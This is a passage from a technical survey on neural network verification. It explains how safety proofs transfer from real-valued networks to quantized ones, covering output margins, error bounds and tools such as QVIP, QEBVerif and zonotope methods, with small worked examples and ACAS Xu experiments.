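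The QVIP paper by Zhang and colleagues includes a six-bit, two-input network small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the first input is an integer from 6 to 14, the second is an integer from 0 to 6, and the second output must not exceed 1.25. Of the 63 possible inputs, (14, 0) gives the largest second output. The hidden values there are 8 and 21, and the output is 16, which represents 1. The property's only coefficient is 1, so the dual norm is 1 and m = 1.25 − 1 = 0.25.

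If a safe output has to satisfy several linear constraints, an error that violates any one of them makes the output unsafe, so the overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins.

### Adding an error to the query

The formula is not enough when the unsafe set is a polytope, meaning that an output is unsafe only if it satisfies several linear inequalities at once. Suppose an output is unsafe if y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1 and y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1. If the output is (0, 0), an error of 0.5 in the maximum norm is enough to satisfy either inequality, but not both. Adding the two inequalities gives y₁ ≥ 1, so the true distance to the unsafe set is 1.

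A verifier can deal with this by choosing the error together with the input. Write the unsafe polytope as Cy ≤ g, with one row of C for each inequality, and let D be an upper bound on the output distance d. The query asks for an input x and an error e such that

$$x \in H, \qquad \lVert e \rVert \le D, \qquad C\,(q(x) + e) \le g.$$

If no such pair exists, every output of q is more than D away from the unsafe set, so f is safe. If a pair exists, m is at most D and the rule can't transfer the proof, though f may still be safe. Once D is known, this one query determines whether the rule applies, without computing m.

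The error adds one real-valued variable eⱼ for each output j. Bounding the error by D in the maximum norm means requiring −D ≤ eⱼ ≤ D for every j. If f − q has separate lower and upper bounds, they can replace −D and D.

A property with a single linear constraint doesn't need the extra variables. Lowering the limit from b to b − D‖a‖\* and verifying q again is enough. In the two-input example with D = 0.2, the lowered limit is 1.05. The second output never exceeds it, so the property transfers. One could also loosen each inequality of an unsafe polytope separately in this way. That is sound, but it can tolerate a much smaller perturbation than the margin allows. In the example with two inequalities, it would stop working at D = 0.5, although the margin is 1.

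### From a yes-or-no answer to the margin itself

Raising D can only make an unsafe output easier to reach, so the query has no solution when D is below m and has one when D is above m. Binary search can therefore locate m. The search starts with one value of D that has no solution and one that does, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains m. Ten queries narrow the interval about a thousandfold. The largest D shown to have no solution is a proven lower bound on m, even if a later query runs out of time.

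The alternative is to make D a variable and have an optimiser find the smallest value that reaches an unsafe output. Zhang and colleagues tried this for a related quantity, the largest input perturbation that a quantized network withstands, but it worked only on small networks. They therefore checked a perturbation of 1, raised the upper limit in fixed steps until the network failed, and then used binary search.

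Their search ends at an exact answer because the perturbations are whole numbers. A search for m can also end at an exact answer because q has finitely many outputs. In the two-input example, m must be a multiple of 1/16. Each solution also gives an actual output of q, and the distance from that output to the unsafe set is an upper bound on m, often a tighter one than the D just tried.

The queries closest to m will probably take longest. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hardest cases were near the largest input perturbation a network could withstand, the same pattern as in the QVIP timeouts. An allowance on the outputs also creates cases where the property only just holds or only just fails. If D is already known, a single query at D is therefore likely to take less time than a search for m.

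### What an incomplete verifier can say

Interval analysis, one of the simplest incomplete methods, tracks the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. In the two-input example, it finds that the hidden values can reach 8 and 27. Combining these gives the second output an upper bound of 18, which represents 1.125. But the hidden value 8 requires the second input to be 0, and 27 requires it to be 6, so they never occur together. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 1.25 − 1.125 = 0.125, half the true value.

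Such a bound is safe to use. Interval analysis is enough to transfer the property if D is 0.1, but if D is 0.2 it returns "unknown", while an exact method proves the transfer. An incomplete verifier can't show that a margin is too small, since its failure may come from loose bounds. A test input can show this, because the distance from any output of q to the unsafe set is an upper bound on m.

### A collision-avoidance property

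ACAS Xu networks score five possible advisories for an aircraft near another aircraft: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The network recommends the advisory with the highest score. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, trained two networks for this task and rounded only their inputs, leaving the weights and hidden values in floating-point arithmetic.

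They tested a property known as φ₉. If an intruder is close, the network must advise "strong left", even if the previous advisory was "weak right". The input region has five dimensions:

- distance to the intruder from 2,000 to 7,000
- angle to the intruder from −0.4 to −0.14 radians
- the intruder's heading from −3.141592 to −3.131592 radians
- own speed from 100 to 150
- the intruder's speed from 0 to 150

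The input grid has only 60 points in this region, so Jia and Rinard evaluated the network on all of them. They published no scores, so the following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Suppose the smallest lead of "strong left" across these points is 0.84 over "clear of conflict", 0.31 over "weak left", 0.52 over "weak right" and 0.60 over "strong right".

Each of the four constraints compares two scores, with coefficients 1 and −1, so its coefficient vector has dual norm 2 when errors are measured in the maximum norm. The smallest lead is 0.31, so m = 0.31/2 = 0.155. An error of that size can produce a tie by raising "weak left" by 0.155 and lowering "strong left" by the same amount.

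If D is 0.1, the lead can shrink only to 0.11, so the proof transfers. If D is 0.2, the lead over "weak left" can fall to −0.09, and the query returns a grid point where this happens. Binary search between these values of D would try 0.15 (no solution), 0.175 (a solution) and 0.1625 (a solution), leaving m between 0.15 and 0.1625. Enumeration makes the search unnecessary because the program already computes every score and only has to keep the smallest lead instead of a pass or fail.

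The list of grid points must include every point to which an input in the region rounds, even if that point lies outside the region. Jia and Rinard define the list this way, but their count of 60 seems to leave some points out. Their grid has 41 angles between −π and π, spaced about 0.157 apart. An intruder at −0.4 radians is in the region, but its angle rounds to −0.471, which is outside it. Adding the grid points at that angle would bring the count to 90. The extra evaluations would take almost no time, but without them m could be too large.

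Even a good margin on this grid may not be enough to transfer the proof. The grid has only four values for each speed, 50 units apart, so d may be large between those values.

### Verifiers that model the rounding exactly

Jia and Rinard checked φ₉ by enumeration in 0.002 seconds on one processor core, both for a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and for one with seven layers of 100. Evaluating all 860,672 grid points took 0.384 seconds on the smaller network and 0.866 seconds on the larger one. ReluVal, a verifier that analyzes the network without input rounding, took 0.622 and 171 seconds, respectively. Like splitting the region, enumeration is infeasible for MNIST images, because there are up to 3^784 images to check if each pixel may move by one step up or down.

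A bit-vector SMT solver treats each number as a string of bits. Henzinger and colleagues made this approach up to three orders of magnitude faster by fixing values that could be worked out in advance, giving each variable only as many bits as it needs, and removing repeated calculations. A real-valued error doesn't fit into a few bits, but for a single constraint one can lower the limit instead and round it down to be safe.

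**Integer linear programming.** QVIP, Zhang and colleagues' tool, encodes each quantized neuron as a staircase function. It introduces one 0/1 variable for each value the neuron can output, and four linear constraints ensure that only the variable for the actual output is 1. A 6-bit neuron needs 64 of these variables, but interval analysis rules out values that can't occur. In the two-input example, one hidden neuron only ranges from 0 to 8, so nine variables are enough. QVIP accepts any property made of integer linear constraints. Adding the error variables would make the problem mixed-integer, which QVIP's solver, Gurobi, can also handle.

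Mistry and colleagues encode the quantized network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) without a staircase function. To divide by a power of two and round down, they introduce an integer variable and confine it to an interval that contains only one integer. For example, shifting 55 by two binary places gives 13.75, so the constraints require an integer between 13.75 − 0.75 and 13.75, which can only be 13. More 0/1 variables encode the ReLU and the clamping. Their method converts the outputs back to real values before it checks the property, so one can add the error at that point without changing anything else.

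In their 2022 experiments, with eight processor threads, this MILP method settled all 100 robustness questions about an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, taking 162 seconds on average. A bit-vector solver finished none of them within an hour. The results were more mixed on 180 ACAS Xu problems, drawn from 45 networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, in 8-bit arithmetic. The MILP method had a median time of 4 seconds, compared with 98 for the bit-vector solver. However, it ran out of time on 20 problems, while the bit-vector solver did so on 5. An engineer checking a particular property might do well to try both.

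**The EQV framework.** The methods above use simpler rounding than common software does. Huang and colleagues built EQV for the quantization scheme in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. This scheme represents numbers using a scale factor and an offset. EQV combines a search for counterexamples, a fast but incomplete analysis that bounds the outputs, and an exact integer program. All three could help determine the margin m. The search can bound m from above by finding outputs close to the unsafe set, the fast analysis bounds it from below, and the integer program can find the exact value between those bounds.

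The table shows how quickly the methods reach their limits on image classifiers. "Settled" means that the verifier found a proof or a counterexample within the time limit. Pixel values range from 0 to 255.

| Verifier | Neurons in hidden layers | Pixel change allowed | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vector SMT (2022 test) | 100 | 2 | 2 hours | 22% |
| QVIP (2022) | 100 | 2 | 2 hours | 97% |
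| Bit-vector SMT (2022 test) | 64 and 32 | 4 | 2 hours | 0% |
| QVIP (2022) | 64 and 32 | 4 | 2 hours | 20% |
| EQV (2023) | 512 and 512 | 4 | 30 minutes | 89% |
| EQV (2023) | 512 and 512 | 8 | 30 minutes | 18% |

The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran both tools on one thread and on the same 6-bit networks. The EQV rows use a different rounding scheme and hardware, so they don't measure how much better EQV is than QVIP. Even so, a network with two layers of 512 neurons is very small by current standards, and doubling the permitted pixel change left most verification questions unresolved.

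None of these experiments included an output error, so the times are for ordinary verification. The encodings are mathematically exact, but Gurobi, which solves the integer programs in all three tools, uses floating-point arithmetic and accepts very small violations. Mistry and colleagues set its tolerance for whole numbers to one part in a billion. A transfer shouldn't depend on a gap between D and m anywhere near that small.

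### Is the quantized network easier to verify?

Verifying q is not in an easier complexity class than verifying f, even though q has finitely many inputs. For both networks, deciding whether some input violates the property is in NP, which means that whenever such an input exists, there is a short certificate of this that a computer can check quickly. For f, the certificate records which ReLUs are active. Fixing them makes the network linear, so linear programming can find the violating input. For q, the certificate is the violating input itself, and checking it means running the network once.

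The added error does not change this. After running q on the input, the checker only has to find a suitable e, which means solving a small linear program if the error is bounded in the maximum norm.

The PSPACE-hardness result of Henzinger and colleagues seemed to show that quantized networks are harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* narrows down when that is true:

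| Network | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (rational) arithmetic | NP-complete | Not applicable |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Full-precision weights, fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Full-precision weights, floating-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

In the last two rows, the problem consists of a full-precision network and the number of bits to run it with. A width of one million takes only seven digits to write, but every value then has a million bits, so a violating input may be too long to serve as a certificate. This can't happen in the second row, because the weights are already stored at the chosen width.

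Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the quantized network, while the 2026 paper attributes it to the richer language for properties. The table suggests that both are needed. The problem remains NP-complete with only bit-vector properties or only a separately specified width. Verifying an ordinary 8-bit network with linear constraints on its outputs is in the same complexity class as verifying its real-valued original.

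Problems in the same complexity class can take different amounts of time to solve, and in practice q often seems harder to verify. A ReLU has two straight pieces, which suits linear programming. The quantized version has a flat step for every value it can output, and the number of steps doubles with each extra bit. Huang and colleagues compared four image classifiers with their quantized versions and found that their verifiers left more questions unresolved for the quantized ones. This is modest evidence, since the networks were small and verifiers for real-valued networks have been developed for longer.

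In the ACAS Xu experiment, by contrast, input rounding cut the time for the larger network from 171 seconds to 0.002 seconds. But this speedup comes from having only five inputs on a coarse grid, and it disappears for images.

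## How is the greatest output distance bounded?

A margin is useful only when compared with an upper bound D on the output distance d. The method that needs the least computation multiplies a few matrix norms, while the exact methods search through the behaviour of both networks together. The methods below bound the difference between f and q without verifying a safety property of either network, so a transfer in either direction can use the result.

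One small example from Zhang and colleagues' QEBVerif paper makes the methods comparable. The real-valued network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.2x_1 - 0.2x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.7x_1 + 0.8x_2), \quad f = 0.3h_1 + 0.7h_2.$$

With two fractional bits, the weights become 1.25, −0.25, −0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75. The hidden values of q are also multiples of 0.25. Each input is a 4-bit integer, which f divides by 15 and q divides by 16, so the two networks start from slightly different numbers. In this example, the first integer ranges from 6 to 12 and the second from 3 to 9.

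That leaves 49 inputs, few enough to try by hand. The greatest difference is 0.152, at the input (6, 8). There f outputs 0.215 and q outputs 0.0625, mainly because q rounds the second hidden neuron down to zero. Nobody can try every input on a network of useful size, so it matters how close a faster method would have come to 0.152 here.

### Multiplying the errors of single layers

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. ReLU's constant is 1. For multiplication by a matrix W, the constant is the matrix norm ‖W‖. When distances are measured in the maximum norm, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

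Rounding has no Lipschitz constant. Two numbers on either side of a rounding threshold can be as close as one likes and still round to results a full step apart. The way around this is to turn f into q one layer at a time, starting at the input. At stage i, compare two hybrid networks. Both use q's layers before layer i and f's layers after it, and they differ only in layer i itself. That layer receives the same values in both hybrids and produces a local error of at most εᵢ. Only real-valued layers come after it, and they do have Lipschitz constants. Adding up the stages with the triangle inequality gives

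$$d \le D = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} \lVert W^{(j)} \rVert.$$

Here n is the number of layers with weights, and ε₀ is the difference between the two networks' inputs. For the other layers,

$$\varepsilon_i = \lVert \tilde W^{(i)} - W^{(i)} \rVert \, X_{i-1} + \lVert \tilde b^{(i)} - b^{(i)} \rVert + \rho_i + c_i.$$

The tilde marks quantized weights and biases read as real numbers. X is an upper limit on the values q passes to the layer, ρ is half a rounding step (zero at the output layer, which doesn't round), and c is the most the upper clamp can cut off. The one benefit of clamping here is that it supplies a limit X for the hidden values without any analysis.

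In the small network, the inputs differ by at most 0.05. The hidden layer has norm 1.5 and the output layer has norm 1, so the input error contributes at most 0.05 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.075. The hidden layer's own error is at most 0.2, with 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 from the weights and 0.125 from rounding. The output layer adds 0.1. The resulting bound is D = 0.375, about two and a half times the true value.

Depth makes this much worse. If every layer has the same norm K and the same local error ε, the formula becomes

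$$D = \varepsilon\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

With ε = 0.01 and K = 2, the sum is 0.07 for three layers, 1.27 for seven, and more than 10,000 for twenty. It stays small at any depth only if K is below 1, which ordinary training does not ensure.

The bound is much larger than the true distance for the random network of Cooke and colleagues, whose exact output distance was 0.5008. Truncation changed each of its weights by less than 0.0001. The weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the absolute values in a row of 50 sum to about 40. An error in the first hidden layer passes through three such matrices, so the bound multiplies it by roughly 40³ = 64,000. The local error there can reach 0.0002, so that layer alone would contribute about 13 to D, which is about 25 times the true distance for the whole network. The gap arises because the formula ignores that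 errors with different signs partly cancel and that many ReLUs are off.

### One network that outputs the difference

Cooke and colleagues got their exact figure by building a single network that computes f(x) − q(x) and then finding the largest output it can produce. The merged network runs the two networks side by side. Its first layer stacks their weights, so that both receive the same input. The layers after that keep them apart with blocks of zeros, and one extra layer at the end subtracts:

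$$
\begin{bmatrix} W^{(1)} \\ \tilde W^{(1)} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
\begin{bmatrix} W^{(i)} & 0 \\ 0 & \tilde W^{(i)} \end{bmatrix} \;\; (1 < i \le n), \qquad
\begin{bmatrix} I & -I \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The biases stack in the same way, except that the final layer has no bias. After layer n, the merged network has computed both f(x) and q(x), and the last matrix takes their difference. So d is the merged network's largest output norm, and any tool that computes reachable sets for ordinary networks can be used to look for it.

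Xiang and Shao use the same construction when the two networks have different depths. They make the depths equal by giving the shallower network extra layers that copy their input unchanged. Quantization doesn't change the depth, so q needs no extra layers.

For the small network, suppose that only the weights are quantized and both versions receive the same unrounded inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. The first merged matrix has four rows, one for each hidden neuron of each network. Both first neurons are always on. The second neurons divide the region into three parts:

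- If x₂ is at most 0.875x₁, both are off, and f − q = 0.0475x₁ + 0.0025x₂.
- If x₂ lies between 0.875x₁ and x₁, only f's neuron is on, and f − q = −0.4425x₁ + 0.5625x₂.
- If x₂ is larger than x₁, both are on, and f − q = 0.12x₁.

The difference is linear on each part, so its greatest size must occur at a corner of one of them. The greatest size is 0.072, at the input (0.6, 0.6). An exact reachability tool does the same on a larger scale, dividing the input region into polyhedra on which the merged network is linear and checking their corners. The number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and merging doubles that number. Cooke and colleagues' example has only one input, which keeps the number of polyhedra manageable.

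Finding the greatest distance exactly depends on the analysis tool as well as on how the merged network is constructed. Because of the zero blocks, the two halves of the merged network are related after the first layer only through their shared input. Interval analysis immediately loses that relation, so for the example with quantized weights it gives D = 0.3285, more than four times the true 0.072. Cooke and colleagues also describe the Moore–Skelboe algorithm, which recovers precision with intervals by repeatedly splitting the input region and concentrating on the pieces that could still contain the maximum.

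The quantized network rounds only weights and biases. If hidden values are rounded too, q becomes a staircase function, which reachability tools for ReLU networks don't accept.

### Semidefinite bounds

Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, take a middle course between norms and exact enumeration. They pose a "similarity problem" for any two networks with the same layer structure, and look for the smallest numbers γ that make the following true for all permitted inputs x₁ to f and x₂ to q:

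$$\lVert f(x_1) - q(x_2) \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \gamma + \gamma_1 \lVert x_1 \rVert_2^2 + \gamma_2 \lVert x_2 \rVert_2^2 + \gamma_x \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert_2^2.$$

Setting the last three terms to zero gives the bound D = √γ in the Euclidean norm, so the margin must also be Euclidean. The input x₂ is x₁ rounded to the input grid, so the bound covers real-valued inputs to f, not only grid points.

The method replaces each nonlinear step with quadratic constraints that the step always satisfies. For y = ReLU(z), these are y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. Quadratic constraints also describe the rounding of the inputs and the limits of the input region. A solver then looks for weights such that the weighted sum of the constraints implies the bound above. This requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the search a semidefinite programming problem. Such problems are convex,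 so the solver doesn't get stuck in a poor local solution. The result is an upper bound that may exceed the exact distance, because the constraints may also allow combinations of values that can't occur in the actual networks.

An inequality can involve neurons of both networks at once, which neither the Lipschitz formula nor interval analysis allows. But Li and colleagues note that semidefinite certificates of this kind take time proportional to the sixth power of the number of neurons, and memory proportional to the fourth. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the time by 64. Zhang and colleagues say the method only scales to tiny networks, such as one with a single input, a single output and up to four hidden layers of 10 neurons.

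Li and colleagues use the same program for pruned networks, putting the pruned weights in the second network. For quantization, they truncate weights, biases and inputs, but assume that hidden values are not rounded and that no number exceeds the representable range. An integer-only network on a chip does not necessarily satisfy either assumption.

### Why subtracting two ranges is loose

An engineer could bound the outputs of f and q separately, using an existing verifier for each, and then subtract. For the small network, interval analysis bounds f between 0.108 and 0.416 and q between 0.0625 and 0.4375. The difference q − f then lies between −0.354 and 0.330, so D = 0.354, which is barely better than the Lipschitz bound.

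The subtraction pairs the highest output of one network with the lowest output of the other, as if they could receive different inputs, so even two copies of the same network would get a large D. The bound also stays loose as q gets more bits, because the ranges depend on the size of the input region as well as the rounding.

Differential analysis propagates an interval for the difference between two networks from layer to layer. Paulsen and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with ReluDiff, a tool for networks with the same layers and slightly different weights. Zhang and colleagues explain that its advantage is that it subtracts part of the difference at each layer, before the difference accumulates. NeuroDiff, from the same year and also by Paulsen's group, approximates the intervals more tightly. Both tools can bound the effect of quantizing weights, but they cannot handle rounded hidden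 values. They are also incomplete, so they may fail to prove a true bound.

### QEBVerif step by step

QEBVerif extends differential analysis to networks with rounded hidden values. It compares f and q only at points on the input grid. For a classifier, it compares only their outputs for the predicted class.

**Weights.** Write x for the values entering a layer of f, x̃ for those entering the same layer of q, and δ for an interval that contains x̃ − x. Before the activation function, the difference in the next layer is

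$$\tilde W\tilde x - Wx = \tilde W(\tilde x - x) + (\tilde W - W)x.$$

Each term on the right side is a small quantity multiplied by a known one. Computing it requires the interval δ from the previous layer, the change in the weights, and an interval for f's values. QEBVerif adds the change in the bias and widens the resulting interval by half a rounding step on each side.

In the small network, half a step is 0.125. For the first hidden neuron, the lowest possible difference is

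$$1.25(-0.05) - 0.25(-0.0125) + 0.05(0.4) - 0.05(0.6) - 0.125 \approx -0.194.$$

The highest value is 0.133. Most of this interval comes from the rounding allowance. For the second hidden neuron, the interval is from −0.204 to 0.123.

**Activations.** Next the difference passes through two unequal functions, ReLU in f and a clamp in q. Over the input region, a ReLU neuron may be always on, always off, or sometimes each. For the quantized neuron there are six possibilities, since the clamp has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Its values before clamping may all lie below zero, all between the limits or all above the upper limit, or they may cross the lower limit, the upper limit or both. That makes 3 × 6 = 18 combinations, compared with nine for two ReLU neurons. Each has its own rule. Some examples:

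- If f's neuron is always on and q's always stays between its limits, neither function changes anything and the difference passes through.
- If f's neuron is always off, it outputs zero, and the difference is whatever q's neuron outputs.
- If f's neuron is always on and q's is always above its upper limit, the difference is that limit minus f's range.
- If both neurons can be on or off and q's never reaches its upper limit, q − f can't fall below minus the highest value of f or rise above the highest value of q. The interval shrinks to fit.

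The last case applies to the second hidden neuron of the example. Its value in f never exceeds 0.2, so the lower end of the interval moves from −0.204 to −0.2. After applying each rule, QEBVerif also intersects the result with the plain difference of the two ranges.

The output layer repeats the weight step without a rounding allowance. For the small network, this gives an interval from −0.245 to 0.118, so D = 0.245. The true greatest distance is 0.152, so this bound is about 60% too high, but it is much closer than the 0.354 obtained by subtracting two ranges.

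Zhang and colleagues also offer a symbolic version. It bounds each neuron of both networks from above and below with linear formulas in the inputs instead of fixed numbers. It subtracts the formulas before inserting the range of the inputs, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel.

The paper shows why the rounding of hidden values matters using a smaller region, with inputs from 8 to 10 and from 5 to 7. The maximum error there is 0.067 when everything is quantized, but 0.04422 when only the weights are quantized and hidden values keep full precision. A method that ignores the rounding of hidden values would therefore report a D that is too small, and a safety proof transferred using that D could be wrong. The 0.067 maximum occurs at the input (9, 6) and assumes that q rounds ties up. At (9, 5), the first hidden neuron's value is exactly halfway between two steps, and rounding ties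 to the even number instead raises the maximum to 0.071.

### How much the differential step gains

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of bounding the difference on MNIST classifiers. For each of 30 images, they let every pixel change by up to 3 out of 255 and asked whether the error in the predicted class's output stays below 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8, which makes 150 questions per network. These are the results for 8-bit networks, with the average width of the error interval followed by the number of bounds proved:

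| Hidden layers | Two ranges subtracted | Differential, intervals | Differential, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 7.95 (64) | 0.89 (135) | 1.02 (136) |
| 2 × 100 | 24.58 (0) | 5.99 (66) | 2.14 (108) |
| 3 × 100 | 55.42 (0) | 40.84 (0) | 3.48 (86) |
| 2 × 512 | 32.43 (1) | 8.99 (50) | 2.39 (128) |
| 4 × 1,024 | 226.1 (0) | 226.1 (0) | 6.20 (27) |

Every method does worse on deeper networks, and the interval version declines most. With four hidden layers, it does no better than plain subtraction. The symbolic version remains useful but takes about twice as long (274 seconds against 126 for the largest network). Nobody knows how many of the 150 bounds for each network are true, so a bound that a method fails to prove may be false.

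On ACAS Xu, the symbolic method did better than subtraction at 8 bits but worse at 4. At 8 bits and the smallest input region, its average error interval had a width of 0.01, against 3.57 for subtraction, and it proved 24 of 25 bounds where subtraction proved none. At 4 bits, subtraction gave a width of 0.70 and proved 15 bounds, while the symbolic method gave 145.7 and proved none. The 4-bit rounding allowance is large, and the symbolic method adds it at every neuron and magnifies it through six hidden layers. The ranges of q can't grow this way because the clamp stops every hidden value just below 4. Both calculations are sound, so it takes little extra work to run both and keep the smaller bound.

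### The exact search

If differential analysis doesn't prove an error bound, QEBVerif hands the question to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs. The program contains a full description of f, a full description of q and the input region, with 0/1 variables for the ReLUs and clamps. It asks for an input where the outputs differ by at least ε. An absolute value isn't linear, so the encoding introduces a variable η that equals q − f when this is positive and zero otherwise. Then

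$$2\eta - (q - f) = |q - f|,$$

and the condition becomes a linear inequality. If the solver finds no such input, d is below ε on the grid. If it finds one, that input shows how far apart the networks can be.

This fallback makes QEBVerif complete. It checks whether every difference is below a given ε, and repeating the check with different values of ε brackets d. Zhang and colleagues did this for a classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, using nine values of ε between 0.5 and 5. As the permitted pixel change grew from 3 to 7, the error of the 8-bit version barely changed, while that of the 4-bit version grew considerably. If the margin m of q is already known, a transfer needs only one check, with ε = m, because the rule requires a proof that every difference is below m.

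The solver had up to an hour and 24 processor threads for each question. The roughly 2,700 questions covered ACAS Xu networks and MNIST networks of up to two layers of 512 neurons. Symbolic differential analysis alone settled 60.19% of them, and adding the solver raised this to 85.67%. Including in the program the intervals that differential analysis had found for the hidden neurons raised it to 88.59%, leaving roughly 300 questions open. The rest of the program already implies these intervals, but including them let the solver rule out combinations sooner. They didn't help on every question.

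### Bounding the distance is as hard as verification

A better encoding is unlikely to remove the time-outs, because deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other on a region is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate. Here, the certificate lists which ReLUs are on in both networks at an input where their outputs are too far apart, similar to the certificate for verifying f alone. For a quantized network, it also lists the integer that each neuron rounds to.

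Deciding whether the distance between two networks always stays below a limit is coNP-hard. If the second network outputs zero everywhere, the distance is the size of the first network's output. The problem is then an ordinary verification problem for the first network, f, and such problems are coNP-hard.

The hard case, in which q always outputs zero, can be a network f paired with its own quantized version. Shrinking the weights of a ReLU network, and its biases to match, only rescales the output. Once every weight and bias is smaller in magnitude than half a rounding step, quantization rounds them all to zero.

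Computing d exactly therefore takes, in the worst case, as much computation as verifying f directly. Incomplete methods avoid this computation by accepting a bound D that is larger than d.

### Zonotopes

The newest bounds among these come from Debbas and colleagues, who use zonotopes for both networks. A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus a sum of noise terms, for example

$$0.64 + 0.24\,\epsilon_1 - 0.04\,\epsilon_2,$$

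where each ε can take any value from −1 to 1. Here ε₁ and ε₂ stand for the two inputs of the small network, and the expression is exactly the first hidden neuron of f. Two neurons that depend on the same input contain the same ε, so later layers can cancel or combine them correctly. Weights and biases cause no loss of precision. Each nonlinear step does, and the method covers the loss with a fresh noise term.

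The new part is the treatment of rounding and clamping. A quantized neuron computes a staircase with a flat stretch at either end. Handling the two operations one after the other would add two noise terms per neuron and ignore the shape of the combination. Debbas and colleagues enclose the whole staircase in a single sloping strip:

$$\lambda x + \mu - e \;\le\; \mathrm{clamp}(\lfloor x \rceil, 0, C) \;\le\; \lambda x + \mu + e.$$

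This takes one noise term of size e. If the neuron's values stay within the clamping limits and cross at least one rounding threshold, the best strip has slope 1 and e = 0.5. If they go past a limit, a flatter strip fits better. The paper proves that its choice gives the narrowest possible strip in each of the six possible cases.

A second version, the constrained zonotope, adds the constraint that the neuron's output lies between the lowest and highest integers it can reach. For each ReLU of f that can be on or off, it also requires the output to be at least zero and at least the ReLU's input. Two linear programs per output then minimize and maximize the difference, each with a two-second limit. If a program reaches the limit, the method uses the plain zonotope bound instead.

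Debbas and colleagues ran both versions and QEBVerif's symbolic analysis on 10 ACAS Xu networks, using three bit-widths (6, 8 and 10) and five region sizes. Every region was around the same input point. The table gives the average width of the error interval across all outputs. The radius is in steps of 1/256 in each input.

| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
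| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The plain version took 1 to 3 milliseconds per run, and the other two took 0.1 to 0.7 seconds. On average, constrained zonotopes gave narrower bounds on small regions, and the symbolic analysis gave narrower bounds on large ones. Much of the constrained zonotopes' advantage on small regions comes from the 6-bit networks. At radius 6, the widths for constrained zonotopes and the symbolic analysis were 5.1 and 34.3 at 6 bits, 5.1 and 7.6 at 8 bits, and 3.7 and 2.8 at 10 bits. The symbolic method is weak at low precision, and its original paper reports the same problem at 4 bits.

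**Independent noise.** The zonotope method has a structural limit that the averages don't show. It propagates f and q separately, each with its own noise terms, even for the inputs, and its own constraints on those terms, and subtracts only at the end. The upper bound on q − f is therefore the highest value found for q minus the lowest found for f, so the method still subtracts two ranges, though tighter ones. Two identical networks would get an error interval twice as wide as their output range, although the true difference is zero. For the small network, the plain version gives D = 0.344, hardly less than the 0.354 from intervals.

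The effect of bit-width shows the same thing. At radius 19, the zonotope bounds change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, while the symbolic bound falls. So most of the zonotope bounds' width must come from the size of the region and from the strips around the nonlinear steps, not from quantization. If a transfer fails on such a region, adding bits to q wouldn't help.

As one remedy, Debbas and colleagues tested letting the two networks share the noise terms for the inputs. In the small network, sharing would reduce D from 0.344 to 0.272. On the ACAS Xu networks it made practically no difference: the average width was 361.18 with sharing and 361.11 without. After six hidden layers, the noise terms added along the way probably outweigh those from the inputs, and the two networks do not share the added terms.

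*Revisiting Differential Verification*, a 2025 paper by Teuber and colleagues, goes further by using differential zonotopes, which track the relationship between the two networks during propagation. Debbas and colleagues cite this approach but don't compare their bounds with it. Combining differential zonotopes with the Debbas strip for rounding and clamping seems the obvious next step, because the strip is tight and the loss of precision comes from analyzing the two networks separately.

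Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Debbas and colleagues compare their error bounds with the margin of a safety property, so their tables don't show whether any proof would transfer. An interval of width 1.4 means that D is at least 0.7. In Xiang and Shao's 2022 experiment with reduced ACAS Xu networks, no proof transferred with a bound above 0.0254. This is at best a rough comparison, because the regions, properties and pairs of networks all differ, and the outputs may not be on the same scale. It does suggest that the 0.01 from the symbolic analysis at 8 bits on a small region is small enough to be useful, and that widths in the hundreds are too large.

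## Which inputs and which arithmetic does the transferred proof cover?

A small bound on the output distance helps only for the inputs and arithmetic it covers. The quantized network q accepts only points on its input grid, while f is also defined at every real point between them. The program called the real-valued network usually runs in floating-point arithmetic, so it doesn't compute f exactly.

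### Between the grid points

Zhang and colleagues define their error bound only for integer inputs. For each integer k on q's input grid, they evaluate f at one matching real number, such as k/255 for an 8-bit pixel, and compare the result with q's output at k.

A network with one input between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons shows why this is not enough:

$$f(x) = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.125) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.25).$$

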